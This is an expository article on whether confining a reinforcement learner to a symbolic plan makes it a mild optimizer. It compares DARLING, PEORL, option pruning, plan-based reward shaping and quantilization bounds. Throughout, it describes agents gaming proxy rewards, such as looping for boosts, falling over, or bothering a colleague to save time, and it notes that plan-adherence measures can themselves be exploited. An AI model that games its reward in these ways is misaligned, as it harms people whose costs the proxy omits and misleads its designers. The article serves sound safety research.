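# Plan-restricted reinforcement learning as a form of mild optimization

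## Plans, reinforcement learning and mild optimization: the basic ideas

Plan-restricted reinforcement learning combines two older methods, automated planning and reinforcement learning. In automated planning, a program uses a written description of how the world behaves to work out a sequence of actions in advance. In reinforcement learning, an agent starts with little or no such description and improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In the combined method, a planner first computes one or more plans, and the agent then learns by trial and error among the behaviors those plans permit. The usual reason for combining them is that the agent can skip most of the exploring by using the plan, and can make up for mistakes in the plan by learning.

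AI safety researchers are also interested in mild optimization, in which an agent pursues a goal without pushing it to extremes. A learner that must follow a plan looks like a candidate, because it is not free to do whatever raises its reward. How good a candidate it is depends on exactly what the plan limits.

### States, policies and returns

The running example is a robot that has to reach a certain room. It comes from *A Synthesis of Automated Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient, Robust Decision-Making* (Leonetti, Iocchi and Stone, 2016), which simulates an office building and gives a mobile robot three kinds of action: approach a door, open a door, and go through a door.

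The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which has four parts. The states are the situations the robot can be in (here, its position and what it has observed about the doors). The actions are what it can do. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The robot also receives a reward after every action, here minus the number of seconds the action took, so waiting 30 seconds at a closed door earns −30. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

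A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of choosing each action. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards, and their sum is the return:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is greater than 0 and at most 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Leonetti and colleagues set it to 1, so the return of a trip is minus its total time. Because returns vary by chance, we compare policies by their expected return, the average over many runs.

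At first, only two of the target room's doors mattered, a1 and a2. Door a1 was open, but a2 was shut and the simulated building contained nobody to open it. A trip through a1 took about 93 seconds, while a robot that kept trying a2 waited there until the five-minute limit. A policy that chooses between the doors by tossing a fair coin has an expected return of ½(−93) + ½(−300), or about −197, while one that always heads for a1 scores −93. *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Yu, Ye and Zhuo, 2023) defines the goal of reinforcement learning as finding an optimal policy, one that no other policy beats from any starting state.

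The learner does not know the transition probabilities or the rewards beforehand, so it has to try actions, record what follows and shift toward those that have brought reward. This can take a very long time. The robot could approach more than 20 doors in any corridor, and an agent that learned without a plan did not complete the first 200 trips in a 48-hour simulation.

### Domain models and plans

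A planner needs a domain model, which is a symbolic description of states and actions. A state is a list of facts, each true, false or unknown, such as "the robot is facing door a1" or "door a1 is open". Every action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, the facts that hold afterwards. The designer adds a starting state and a goal ("the robot is in the target room"), and the planner searches for a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the last state satisfies the goal. This sequence is a plan, and each action in it is a plan step. Yu and colleagues mention the Planning Domain Definition Language as one notation for such models. Leonetti's group used a form of logic programming.

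The robot starts in a room, in front of an open door b1. One of its two shortest plans has four steps.

| Plan step | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Go through door b1 | Robot faces b1; b1 is open | Robot is in the corridor |
| Approach door a1 | No other door lies between robot and a1 | Robot faces a1 |
| Open door a1 | Robot faces a1; a1 is closed | a1 is open |
| Go through door a1 | Robot faces a1; a1 is open | Robot is in the target room |

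The model leaves out much of what the Markov decision process contains, including probabilities and durations. Both of the shortest plans went through door b1, but the fastest route turned out to be a plan with more steps that went through door b2. The third row is also wrong, because the robot had not yet seen a1 and assumed it was closed, when it had been open all along.

The gap between model and reality is larger for the action "open door". The robot had no arm, so it displayed a request on its screen and waited 30 seconds for a passer-by to open the door. In the model the door is then open, but in the simulator it never opened. A robot that relied on planning alone would compute a new plan, find that the shortest one still went through the same door, and ask again, even where another way in existed. Leonetti and colleagues blame such brittleness on overlooked details, misdescribed dynamics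 and violated assumptions, and they regard some approximation as unavoidable in any domain of interest. A model with probabilities would be more accurate, but planning with it would be slower. It could also go out of date. When the team moved to a real robot in the real building, students answered its questions eagerly at first but soon began to ignore it.

We should also expect gaps for a more general reason. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a person playing a video game, who might hold the entire game in mind, with an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Such an agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. An office robot will therefore lack a complete model, though a planner for a board game may well have one.

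Some gaps in a model make the plan fail, as with the shut door. Each futile wait reduces the reward by 30 points, so a learner that can choose among several plans eventually gives up on that door. This is the idea behind Leonetti's own method, DARLING, which plans first and learns within the plans. Other gaps don't stop the plan from working. If the model has no fact for "a person is being disturbed", no precondition can require the robot to avoid disturbing people and no effect can record that it has disturbed someone. The planner therefore cannot exclude plans that disturb people, and the robot's travel time may not reveal the omission.

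### What the reward leaves out

A real robot in the same study had to find a particular member of staff, person B, who was often out or had his door closed. After about 60 attempts, the learner that combined planning with reinforcement learning had settled on driving straight to the office of person A, who was reliably at his desk, and asking him where B was. This is an excellent way to save time, but a reward for speed does not account for whether A minds being asked.

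The reward used for training is in that sense a proxy reward: a measurable stand-in that may leave out things the designer cares about. The harm it fails to register is the unknown cost, which is zero or more for every behavior. For a behavior *b*,

$$\text{value to the designer}(b) = \text{proxy reward}(b) - \text{unknown cost}(b).$$

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) similarly splits performance into an explicit reward that the agent receives and an implicit reward that it does not. The implicit reward can also be positive, as when the proxy misses something good. If we consider only costs, we assume that the proxy overestimates performance, which is the dangerous kind of error when an agent works hard to raise the proxy.

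Many agents have exploited the difference between the two. Carey cites a program that learned the boat-racing game CoastRunners and maximized its score by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race, and simulated walkers that evolved long legs and gained speed by falling over. In his own experiments, an agent rewarded for leaning forward, as people do when they hop along, leaned forward and fell on its face. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of work on the subject, gives a hypothetical example with higher stakes, in which an agent tasked with winning money on the stock market has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

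In many such cases the proxy is reasonable over the range of ordinary behavior. Leaning forward does go with hopping forward. The relation breaks only at the extreme, which is where a maximizer ends up. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this as extremal Goodhart, one of four forms of Goodhart's law (roughly, that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimizes for it). A proxy that is merely noisy causes milder trouble, because the highest-scoring option is somewhat worse than you would expect from its score but is still a sensible bet. In the extremal case, the highest-scoring options belong to a different population from the ones that made the proxy look trustworthy.

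Suppose the robot has 10,000 ways of reaching the room. For nearly all of them, quicker is better for everybody, but the ten quickest involve cutting through groups of people at full speed. A robot that picks a way at random does harm on average once in 1,000 trips, while one that picks the quickest does harm on every trip. A designer who inspects 100 randomly chosen trips has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no harmful one. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the breakdown may be invisible under weak optimization, and that the behavior then changes sharply as the optimization gets stronger. Good results from a half-trained learner are therefore weak evidence about how the fully trained one will behave.

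### Optimizing less hard

One response is to improve the proxy. Another is to keep the proxy but have the agent optimize it less strongly. Taylor et al. (2016) call this mild optimization and pose the problem of designing a system that reaches its goal pretty well, with pretty high probability, using plans that are clever enough but not as clever as possible. *Mild optimization*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a mild optimizer that is asked to paint one car pink, does so, and then stops.

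It is hard to specify when an agent should stop. An agent that maximizes its expected score has a reason to go to absurd lengths even if its goal is fully achievable, such as a score of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The world is uncertain, and a 0.9999 chance of a pink car beats a 0.999 chance. Another approach is satisficing, which means accepting any course of action whose chance of success clears a threshold, say 95 percent. Arbital points out that this permits mild behavior without requiring it, because an extreme solution also clears the threshold. That solution might even be to build a second agent that does maximize. Taylor et al. give the example of a system that has to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9 percent probability. The first strategy it considers could be to make as many as physically possible.

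This matters for plans, because the goal of a plan is also a yes-or-no matter. The robot is either in the room or not. But such a goal does not give a plan-restricted learner a natural stopping point that would make it mild, because the goal is only half of the specification. The reward still ranks all the ways of reaching the goal, down to the second, and the learner still looks for the best of them.

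Mildness concerns how hard an agent searches, whatever it searches for, so it also differs from having little effect on the world. An agent told to keep its side effects small might pursue that aim as relentlessly as any other, and Arbital notes that optimizing an impact measure to the last decimal place is likely to expose any flaw in the measure.

When Taylor and her co-authors wrote, they knew of no clear way to measure optimization for this purpose, and so no clear way to penalize too much of it. They could point to loosely related techniques, such as stopping a training run early or limiting a chess program's search depth so that people can enjoy playing it. The most developed proposal they cite is the quantilizer. It ranks the behaviors of a trusted source, or base policy, by proxy reward and draws at random from the top fraction *q*. The base policy might be a set of human demonstrations.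 Demski and Garrabrant describe the idea as "optimize this some, but don't optimize too much." Carey shows that, for any proxy reward, the quantilizer chooses no behavior more than 1/*q* times as often as the base policy does. Suppose the base policy in the invented example picks evenly among the 10,000 ways of reaching the room. A quantilizer that draws from the quickest 1 percent then does harm on one trip in ten, far more often than the base policy and far less often than the maximizer.

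A plan, by contrast, rules out some ways of reaching the room altogether but doesn't limit how strongly the learner may favor one of the remaining ways over another. This could still be the same kind of limit as a quantilizer's, because a plan that rules out nearly everything leaves so little to choose from that reward cannot pull behavior far from what the designer would trust. But it could also be a different kind, because if even one permitted behavior combines a high reward with a high unknown cost, the learner may choose it every time, however much else the plan forbids.

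## Confining a learner to a plan: the designs and what each leaves free

A plan can limit which actions a learner may choose, or it can change the learner's reward and leave every action available. In some systems, the planner also uses the learner's results to compute a different plan. Whether any of these designs makes the learner mild depends on what it still maximizes under the plan.

DARLING, the method behind the office robot, restricts actions outright, and its designers tested it in three settings.

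### How DARLING works

The designer supplies a domain model and a mapping *o*, which translates each real situation into one of the model's symbolic states. The planner finds the length *l* of the shortest plan, and then generates every plan whose length is at most

$$L = \mu \cdot l, \qquad \mu \ge 1.$$

Leonetti and colleagues set μ to 1.5 in every experiment. The office robot shows why μ should be larger than 1. Its two shortest plans had four steps each and went through door b1, but the fastest route went through b2 and then a1. Setting μ to 1 would have excluded that route, while 1.5 admits plans of up to six steps. An earlier system by Malcolm Ryan kept only the shortest plans, which works only if the actions that are best in reality are also best in the model. A larger μ makes it possible to use a worse model, but planning takes longer and the learner has more behavior to try. There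 is no formula for the right value, and without knowing the true returns in advance, nobody can guarantee that the plans include the best behavior.

Many of the longer plans contain pointless actions. A plan is redundant if you can cut a run of consecutive actions out of it and still have a valid plan. Examples are plans that include walking in a circle or an unnecessary stop to paint a wall. DARLING discards a plan if it contains a loop or if a quick search finds a run of actions that can be cut. In a test with 1,000 random goals, this filter kept exactly as many plans as an exhaustive search and took 2.21 seconds on average instead of 3.93. The filter also helps slightly with side effects because it removes planned actions that do nothing for the goal, but it does not remove harmful shortcuts, since those help reach the goal.

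DARLING then merges the remaining plans into a partial policy, a rule that gives, for each state, the set of actions the learner may choose from:

$$\pi_L(s) = \{\, a \mid \text{some plan in } \Pi(L) \text{ takes action } a \text{ in state } o(s) \,\}$$

Here Π(*L*) is the set of accepted plans. A partial policy only lists the actions and leaves their probabilities to the learner. In one test domain, the list included 106 of the 1,526 available moves.

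The merged policy permits more than the plans it came from. Suppose the shortest route takes four steps and the limit is six. One accepted plan reaches a hallway after four steps and the goal after two more, while another reaches the same hallway after two steps and then needs four. In the hallway, the partial policy lists both ways of continuing, so the robot can take the slow way in and the slow way out. That route takes eight steps, which exceeds the limit, and appears in no accepted plan. Reading the plans one by one would miss such combinations, so anyone checking the sanctioned set has to inspect the partial policy.

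Leonetti's group used an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), which estimates the return that will follow each listed action in each state. After each action, it moves its estimate for that action toward the sum of the reward just received and its estimate for the next action. The parameter λ, here 0.9, controls how strongly each correction also changes the estimates for earlier actions. With probability 0.8 the robot takes the listed action with the highest estimate, and otherwise it picks a listed action at random. The best policy it can learn is the best one within the partial policy, which may be worse than the best policy overall.

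Sometimes the robot unexpectedly ends up in a state for which no plan lists an action. The planner then computes new plans from that state, and DARLING adds their actions to its existing lists. It never removes any, so the sanctioned set can only grow during training, and the room for optimization grows with it.

Leonetti and colleagues also give a more general rule, which admits an action if its value in the model is within a threshold of the best value there. When value is measured by plan length, the shortest plan starting with that action can be at most μ times as long as the shortest plan of all. The rule ignores the action's actual cost. The researchers count this as a strength, because the learner will learn costs from experience even if the model is wildly wrong about them. But the rule also treats a six-step plan through a crowded meeting the same as a six-step plan through an empty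 corridor, and the learner can learn only the costs that the reward includes.

The method's designers also recommend optimistic models, which overestimate what actions achieve, because planning for the worst case might rule out a good route when it is unclear whether a robot will find a door open. They prove that, with a suitable threshold, an optimistic model without probabilities admits every action that a model with probabilities would admit. This optimism makes sense when the main concern is missing a good policy, but not when it is preventing harm.

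### What the experiments measured

The first experiment used a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The agent could reach the goal directly through a door or walk around a wall. The door was certain to be closed in the first episode, and the probability of this fell steadily to zero over 600 episodes. Each move carried a penalty of between 1 and 4 points, with the highest penalties along the wall. The domain model contained neither the penalties nor the probabilities. The best policy was to go around the wall until episode 200 and straight through the door after that.

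Leonetti's group ran 500 trials of 800 episodes each. Over the first five episodes, the DARLING agent's average reward was about −100, while a learner without a plan averaged about −2,250 because it wandered over the entire grid. The DARLING agent also learned that the door had become worth trying and switched to it at around episode 400. The unrestricted learner still hadn't switched when the trials ended. To discover the new route, it would have had to make eight random moves in a row against its learned policy. The DARLING agent needed only one random step north, because the partial policy did not allow it to turn back.

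In the simulated office, door a1 was open for the first 200 episodes. Then it closed and door a2 opened. After another 200 episodes, a better route opened through two other doors. The DARLING agent found the best route for each phase in all ten simulations.

The real robot ran three to five hours a day for about two weeks, on one navigation task and two tasks that involved finding a person. The researchers tested DARLING for ten days and a planning-only agent for three. They left out the unrestricted learner, which had already proved impractical in simulation. In the navigation task, the planning agent sometimes waited at a closed door until the 15-minute limit, which the DARLING agent never reached. In the search for person A, the DARLING agent learned after about 40 episodes to go straight to his office, which took about two minutes. The planning agent averaged a little under ten minutes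 because it always went to the lab first and asked whoever was there.

In the office trial, the researchers stopped the planner after ten seconds to keep the robot responsive, and the robot worked with whatever plans the planner had found by then. They acknowledge that such a deadline gives no control over which plans are included. This matters for anyone who wants to use the plan as a safeguard, because the set of plans the robot was allowed to follow depended partly on what the planner happened to find in time.

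All three experiments measured learning speed and task success. None measured unknown cost, such as how often the robot interrupted people.

The results suggest, however, that restricting a learner to a plan does not always make it a milder optimizer. The restricted learner collected far more reward than the unrestricted one from the beginning, and it found the new optimum in the grid when the unrestricted learner could not. The plan removed mostly bad options, which let the learner get closer to the maximum of its reward with a practical amount of training. With unlimited training, having fewer choices could make it the weaker optimizer.

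### Using the plan as a hint

A gentler way to use a plan is reward shaping, which gives the learner extra reward for intermediate progress. Careless shaping changes what the learner learns to do. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of playing to win.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer assigns each state a potential Φ(*s*), a rough score for how promising the state is, and the learner receives an additional reward for every move from *s* to *s′*:

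$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In plan-based versions, such as one that Grześ and Kudenko proposed in 2008, the potential comes from a symbolic plan and draws the learner along it. Stepping forward earns a bonus, but stepping back costs the same amount (when γ = 1), so going back and forth gains nothing. Over a whole episode, from the first state *s*₀ to the last state *s*ₜ, the intermediate terms cancel:

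$$\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \gamma^k F(s_k, a_k, s_{k+1}) = \gamma^t\,\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential of every final state is zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) is left. That amount is the same whatever the learner does, so the shaping cannot change which policy is best. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), this holds however inaccurate the potential is, and even if it changes during training.

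This guarantee is attractive to a designer who wants faster learning, because a bad plan can slow the learner down but cannot mislead it permanently. That fits the finding in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) that plan-based shaping is robust to errors in the plan. But the guarantee is a problem for a designer who wants mildness, because the plan forbids nothing. If the policy with the highest proxy reward does harm, it is still optimal after shaping, and a good potential helps the learner find it sooner.

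Some versions give up part of the guarantee. Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021), in *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, require only that shaping preserve the agent's long-term behavior. This allows stronger hints from an approximate plan, and in simulated robotic manipulation their agents needed significantly less experience to learn than with the strict form. The relaxation gives the plan more influence over how the agent reaches the goal, but it still doesn't rule anything out.

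### Pruning options

DARLING's learner chooses among symbolic actions such as "approach door a1", and other software drives the wheels. In other designs, the agent also learns the lower level, using options. An option is a lower-level policy with a termination condition, and here it carries out one plan step. The full definition, which *PEORL* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2018) uses, also includes the set of states in which the agent may start the option, and expresses the termination condition as a probability of stopping in each state. An option for "open the door" could start when the robot faces a closed door, try various movements of the handle, and stop when the door is open.

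Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Symbolic Planning Models in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use a plan to decide which options a learner may select. One of their test domains is a small office where an agent fetches coffee and mail. They train an option for each kind of observation that a planning action should produce, such as reaching the coffee machine. A planner then finds a plan, and a second program loosens it into a partial-order plan, which keeps only the ordering that matters. For example, the agent must fetch the coffee before delivering it, but may fetch the mail before or after the coffee.

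A simple record of progress, called a reward machine, tracks which steps the agent has completed and pays a reward of 1 when it finishes the last one. If *u* is the current state of this machine and δ(*u*, *o*) is the state it would be in after option *o*, the learner may select only from

$$\Omega(u) = \{\, o \mid \delta(u, o) \neq u \,\}.$$

The learner may only choose options that advance the plan. Because the discount factor is 0.9, finishing one step later multiplies the reward by 0.9, so the learner maximizes speed.

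The comparison learners had the same options and rewards but could select any option at any time, so the experiments isolate the effect of pruning well. After 10,000 training episodes in the office, the pruned learner's solutions were about 3 steps longer than the best known ones. Solutions found without pruning were more than 12 steps longer, and those of an agent that followed one fixed sequence of options were about 6 steps longer. In a continuous world with moving animals, the pruned learner found a shorter solution than its unpruned counterpart in 86.7 percent of 8,000 experiments. As with DARLING, the restriction brought the learner closer to the maximum.

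The fixed sequence is as strict as a plan can be, since it leaves no choice between options, but the agent still kept refining the policy inside each option. The office also contains squares that the agent must not step on, and neither of the two example actions that Illanes and colleagues print, for getting and delivering coffee, mentions them. A plan made of such steps prescribes where the agent must stop but not which squares it crosses on the way.

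A weaker restriction uses the domain model without a plan. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each action has a symbolic precondition, and the system masks actions whose preconditions fail. This prevents illegal actions, but the learner may take any legal one, whether or not it belongs to a sensible plan.

### Letting the reward choose the plan

So far the planner has had no access to the reward. In PEORL it does. The agent carries out a plan by running one option per step, and for each step it learns a gain, which is an estimate of the average reward that the step brings. Adding these up gives the quality of the plan:

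$$\text{quality}(\Pi) = \sum_{(s,a)\,\in\,\Pi} \rho(s,a),$$

where ρ(*s*, *a*) is the learned gain of taking action *a* in state *s*. The agent then asks the planner for a plan of higher quality than the last one. Steps that it hasn't tried yet count as extremely valuable, which pushes the planner to include them. The process ends when no better plan exists.

Yang and colleagues demonstrate this with a taxi that has to deliver a passenger on a grid. In one version, they added a large reward for passing through a particular square before the drop-off. The domain model included whether the taxi had visited the square, but not the reward for doing so. A planning-only agent always took the shortest route, which missed the square, and two learners without a planner also failed to find the reward. PEORL tried longer and longer plans, found the reward, and settled on a route through the square.

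The researchers added the extra reward on purpose, but the same search would have found a bonus mistakenly given for something they didn't want. PEORL's plan restrains the agent much less over the whole of training than at any single moment. While the agent executes one plan, it uses only the options in that plan. Over training, however, it can move to any plan that the domain model allows, and it chooses among them by reward. The domain model restrains the agent throughout. The taxi never attempted an improper pick-up or drove into a wall, because the model rules these out. In a second domain, the model didn't include bumpers, and the agent learned to avoid them because hitting them carried a penalty of up to 30 points.

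Newer systems use a similar loop. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines options with a planner that seeks the plan with the highest cumulative reward. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model proposes plans and a learner tries each of them several times. The language model is then trained further with the more successful plans as preferred examples, so over time it proposes more plans that the learner succeeds with.

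Learning can also extend the domain model. *SPOTTER* (Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that has to unlock a door with a ball in front of it. Its model contains no action for moving the ball, so no plan exists. The agent explores with its basic movements until it reaches a state from which it can plan, learns a policy for getting there reliably, and adds this policy to the model as a new action that it can also use in later plans. In such a system, the designer's original model no longer bounds the sanctioned set, because the agent leaves the plan exactly when planning fails.

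### Paying the learner to follow the plan

A designer can also put the plan into the reward directly. Ye, Arenz and Kersting (2025), in *Learning from Less*, built a planner called Dylan for this purpose. It selects a plan, and the learner receives a bonus for achieving the effect of each step, provided it achieves them in order. Let *b* be the size of the bonus. When the learner reaches the next expected effect, it earns

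$$r_{\text{plan}} = \max\left(b - \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{steps allowed}},\ 0\right),$$

and for everything else it earns nothing extra. The learner maximizes this bonus plus the ordinary reward from the environment.

The formula resembles shaping, but the bonuses don't cancel because the learner never has to give one back, so the best policy can change. Suppose one route to the goal earns 0.9 from the environment and a slower one earns 0.7, and the plan follows the slower route and adds three bonuses of 0.3. The slower route now earns 1.6, so the learner takes it. If a third route earned 2 from the environment, the learner would ignore the plan and take that route instead. Following the plan is only one source of reward, and a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it.

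The learner is also rewarded for effects as the symbolic description represents them. Any way of making "the agent has the key" true brings the bonus, and a faster way brings a larger one. Ye and colleagues recognized that such rewards can backfire. A second version of Dylan adds a small reward at every time step for being on a promising path, and they subtract a constant to keep that reward negative. Otherwise the agent might have avoided finishing so that it could keep collecting the reward.

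Dylan helped most where exploration was hardest. In a 16-by-16 grid with keys and doors, a standard learning algorithm called PPO converged only with Dylan's help, though the curves average just three runs. In another experiment, more relevant to safety, Dylan worked as a planner that strings together ready-made skills, and one of the doors led to a trap. Algorithms trained only to reach the goal almost always reached it, but one of them, PPO, avoided the trap in only 42 percent of runs, compared with 98.2 percent for Dylan. This is good evidence that a planner can enforce a rule that the reward omits. But Dylan's task included avoiding the trap, so the experiment tests a hazard that the designers knew about and wrote down.

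### Language-model agents

Recent work applies similar ideas to language models that carry out tasks in several steps. Their plans are usually ordinary text rather than the output of a symbolic planner. In *PilotRL* (2025), a strong model writes several possible plans for a task and selects one. A second model, the executor, learns to carry it out. In the first stage of training, the executor's reward is the sum of three scores: whether its output has the right format, whether it completes the task, and how well each action matches the current plan step. The strong model assigns the last score.

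*Plan Before Search* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions by searching for documents. It first splits the question into sub-questions and then reasons about each in turn. Part of its reward measures how many words its reasoning shares with the corresponding sub-question. The simplest way to maximize that overlap would be to copy the sub-question, so the designers added a threshold to the reward to discourage this. Adherence to a plan is hard to measure, and any measure of it is a proxy that the learner may exploit.

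Neither system forbids departing from the plan. An executor that departs loses some reward, but it can still gain overall if the departure makes success likely enough. *VAM* (2026) shows how a penalty can become a prohibition. It trains language models on chess with a list of currently permitted moves, though the list does not come from a plan. A move outside the list incurs a fixed penalty and ends the attempt. As the penalty grows without limit, the probability that the best policy assigns to such moves falls to zero, which has the same effect as removing them. With a finite penalty, the best policy could still include an unlisted move wherever every permitted one leads to something worse.

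This kind of prohibition still leaves the learner free to choose among the moves on the list. The same is true of DARLING's partial policy and the pruned options, which are the strictest designs here.

| Design | What it forbids | What the learner still maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| DARLING | Actions that no accepted plan takes in the current state | Proxy reward, over all listed actions and all combinations of them |
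| Potential-based shaping from a plan | Nothing | Proxy reward, with the same best policy as before |
| Option pruning (Illanes and colleagues) | Options that do not advance the plan | Speed of completing the plan, through the order of steps and the behavior inside each option |
| PEORL | Symbolic actions that the domain model rules out and, while a plan is running, options outside it | Reward inside each option and across all valid plans |
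| Dylan as a reward model | Nothing | Environment reward plus bonuses for achieving plan steps in order |
| *PilotRL*, first stage | Nothing | Task success, correct format and another model's rating of adherence |
| *Plan Before Search* | Nothing | Answer quality, correct format and word overlap with the plan |

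## What quantilization and base-policy constraints guarantee

Quantilization and KL penalties start from a base policy and restrict how far the learner can move from it in pursuit of reward. They limit how often the learner chooses each behavior, which a list of permitted moves does not do. Their proofs make them a useful standard for judging plans, but the proofs depend on conditions that are easy to overlook.

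### The quantilizer's bound

Let *D*(*b*) be the probability that the base policy produces behavior *b*, where *b* is a whole course of behavior, such as one trip to the target room. To build a *q*-quantilizer, rank all behaviors by proxy reward and work down from the top until their base probabilities add up to *q*. The agent then draws from this group in the same proportions as the base policy would:

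$$Q(b) = \begin{cases} D(b)/q & \text{if } b \text{ ranks above the cut-off} \\ \text{whatever probability is left} & \text{if } b \text{ is at the cut-off} \\ 0 & \text{if } b \text{ ranks below it} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the base policy picks the best of three behaviors with probability 5 percent, the second-best with 10 percent, and the worst with 85 percent. A 0.1-quantilizer picks the best behavior half the time (0.05/0.1) and the second-best, which sits at the cut-off, the other half. With *q* = 1, the agent imitates the base policy. As *q* approaches 0, it always picks the best behavior that the base policy ever shows.

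Now let *c*(*b*) be the unknown cost of behavior *b*. The definition ensures that *Q*(*b*) is never more than *D*(*b*)/*q*. Since *c*(*b*) is never negative, we can multiply both sides by it and add up over all behaviors:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_b Q(b)\,c(b) \;\le\; \sum_b \frac{D(b)}{q}\,c(b) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

A 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. These bounds hold even if nobody knows what the harm is or which actions cause it.

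The bound is exact in the example with 10,000 ways of reaching the room, where the 0.01-quantilizer does harm 100 times as often as the base policy. If the harmful ways were scattered evenly through the ranking, the quantilizer would do harm no more often than the base policy.

The bound is a multiple of the base policy's expected harm, so designers can only be as sure of the bound as they are of that harm. A 0.01-quantilizer is guaranteed to do harm on at most one trip in 100 only if the base policy does harm on at most one in 10,000. To establish that with 95 percent confidence, you would have to inspect about 30,000 of the base policy's trips and find no harm in any.

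A smaller *q* makes a quantilizer a stronger optimizer but can worsen its guarantee. If the base policy's average unknown cost is *k*, the quantilizer's guaranteed value is its expected proxy reward minus *k*/*q*. Suppose *k* is equivalent to one second of travel time. If the quickest tenth of trips saves 20 seconds on average, a 0.1-quantilizer guarantees a gain of at least 20 − 10 = 10 seconds over the base policy's travel time. If the quickest hundredth saves 30 seconds, a 0.01-quantilizer guarantees only 30 − 100 = −70 seconds, although it may do better in practice than the 0.1-quantilizer.

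### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Jessica Taylor introduced the quantilizer in *Quantilizers* (2016) and proved that it is optimal when the designer knows only that the unknown cost is never negative and averages at most *k* under the base policy. Under these conditions, no other rule with the same worst-case cost earns more proxy reward.

The argument has two steps. Take any rule *S*, and find the behavior *b*\* that it favors most compared with the base policy. Let *t* be the density ratio there, *S*(*b*\*)/*D*(*b*\*). In the worst case, all the unknown cost sits on *b*\*. It can be as large as *k*/*D*(*b*\*), because the base policy's average is then exactly *k*. The average under *S* is

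$$S(b^*)\cdot\frac{k}{D(b^*)} = t\,k.$$

The worst-case cost of any rule is therefore *k* times its largest density ratio. To keep the worst case at *k*/*q* or less, a rule must choose each behavior at most 1/*q* times as often as the base policy does. The second step is to find the most rewarding rule under that cap, which is the quantilizer. It gives the most rewarding behavior as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next best, until no probability is left.

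This result is why we measure optimization pressure by the largest density ratio. A plan alone does not limit that ratio. A plan-restricted learner that settles on one permitted behavior *b* chooses it with probability 1, so its density ratio is 1/*D*(*b*). If the base policy produces *b* once in 10,000 trips, the worst-case cost is 10,000*k*, however many other behaviors the plan rules out.

"Optimal" refers only to the worst case. A designer who knows more about the cost, for example that it always involves people in the corridor, can write that into the reward or the domain model and may do better than a quantilizer.

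### What the guarantee needs

Carey examined what happens when the proxy can also miss good things. He makes a slightly weaker assumption than non-negative cost, namely that whatever the proxy leaves out is worth at least −*k* on average under the base policy. The best guarantee then depends on how good or bad the omitted part can be.

| What the proxy may leave out | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
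|---|---|---|
| Unlimited harm, and benefits of at most *c* | A quantilizer | Its expected proxy reward, minus *k*/*q*, minus *c*(1 − *q*)/*q* |
| Harm of at most *c*, and unlimited benefits | Maximizing or plain imitation, whichever guarantees more | Highest proxy reward minus *c*, or the base policy's expected proxy reward minus *k* |
| Unlimited harm and unlimited benefits | Plain imitation | The base policy's expected proxy reward minus *k* |

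Unrecorded benefits cause trouble because they can hide harm in the average. Suppose half of the base policy's trips do 100 points of good that the proxy misses, and the other half do 100 points of harm. The average is zero, so the base policy looks harmless. But if the harmful trips are quicker, a 0.5-quantilizer selects exactly those trips and loses 100 points every time. MIRI lists this among the known weaknesses of quantilizers, which behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly. Defining unknown cost as never negative excludes this case by assumption, so a designer should check whether that assumption is reasonable for the task.

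The guarantee also depends on the base policy's coverage. If the base policy never shows some behavior, its average loss doesn't limit how harmful that behavior could be, so any rule that gives the behavior even a little probability could have unlimited loss. A quantilizer avoids this because it draws only from what the base policy does, but many other combinations of imitation and optimization don't. In a continuous setting, such as a robot that can drive along any curve, each exact path typically has a base probability of zero. Carey points out that an algorithm that settles on a single action there has no bound on its loss, even if it chose that action by maximizing a weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations.

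A planner computes behavior from a domain model rather than from demonstrations, so it can allow a route that no trusted person has ever taken. DARLING's merged policy can even allow routes that appear in none of its accepted plans. No base policy provides evidence that such routes are safe, and the planner establishes only that they reach the goal in the model.

A satisficer may build a second agent that maximizes, which defeats the purpose of satisficing. A good base policy can largely prevent this in a quantilizer, which builds maximizers at most 1/*q* times as often as the base policy does. If the trusted people behind the base policy almost never build them, the quantilizer seldom will either.

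### When the proxy is bad at the top

Even with a suitable base policy, quantilization cannot make a proxy safe if its high values always come with serious harm. If every trip under one minute requires driving through a crowd, a quantilizer with a *q* small enough to draw only from those trips does harm every time, just as a maximizer would.

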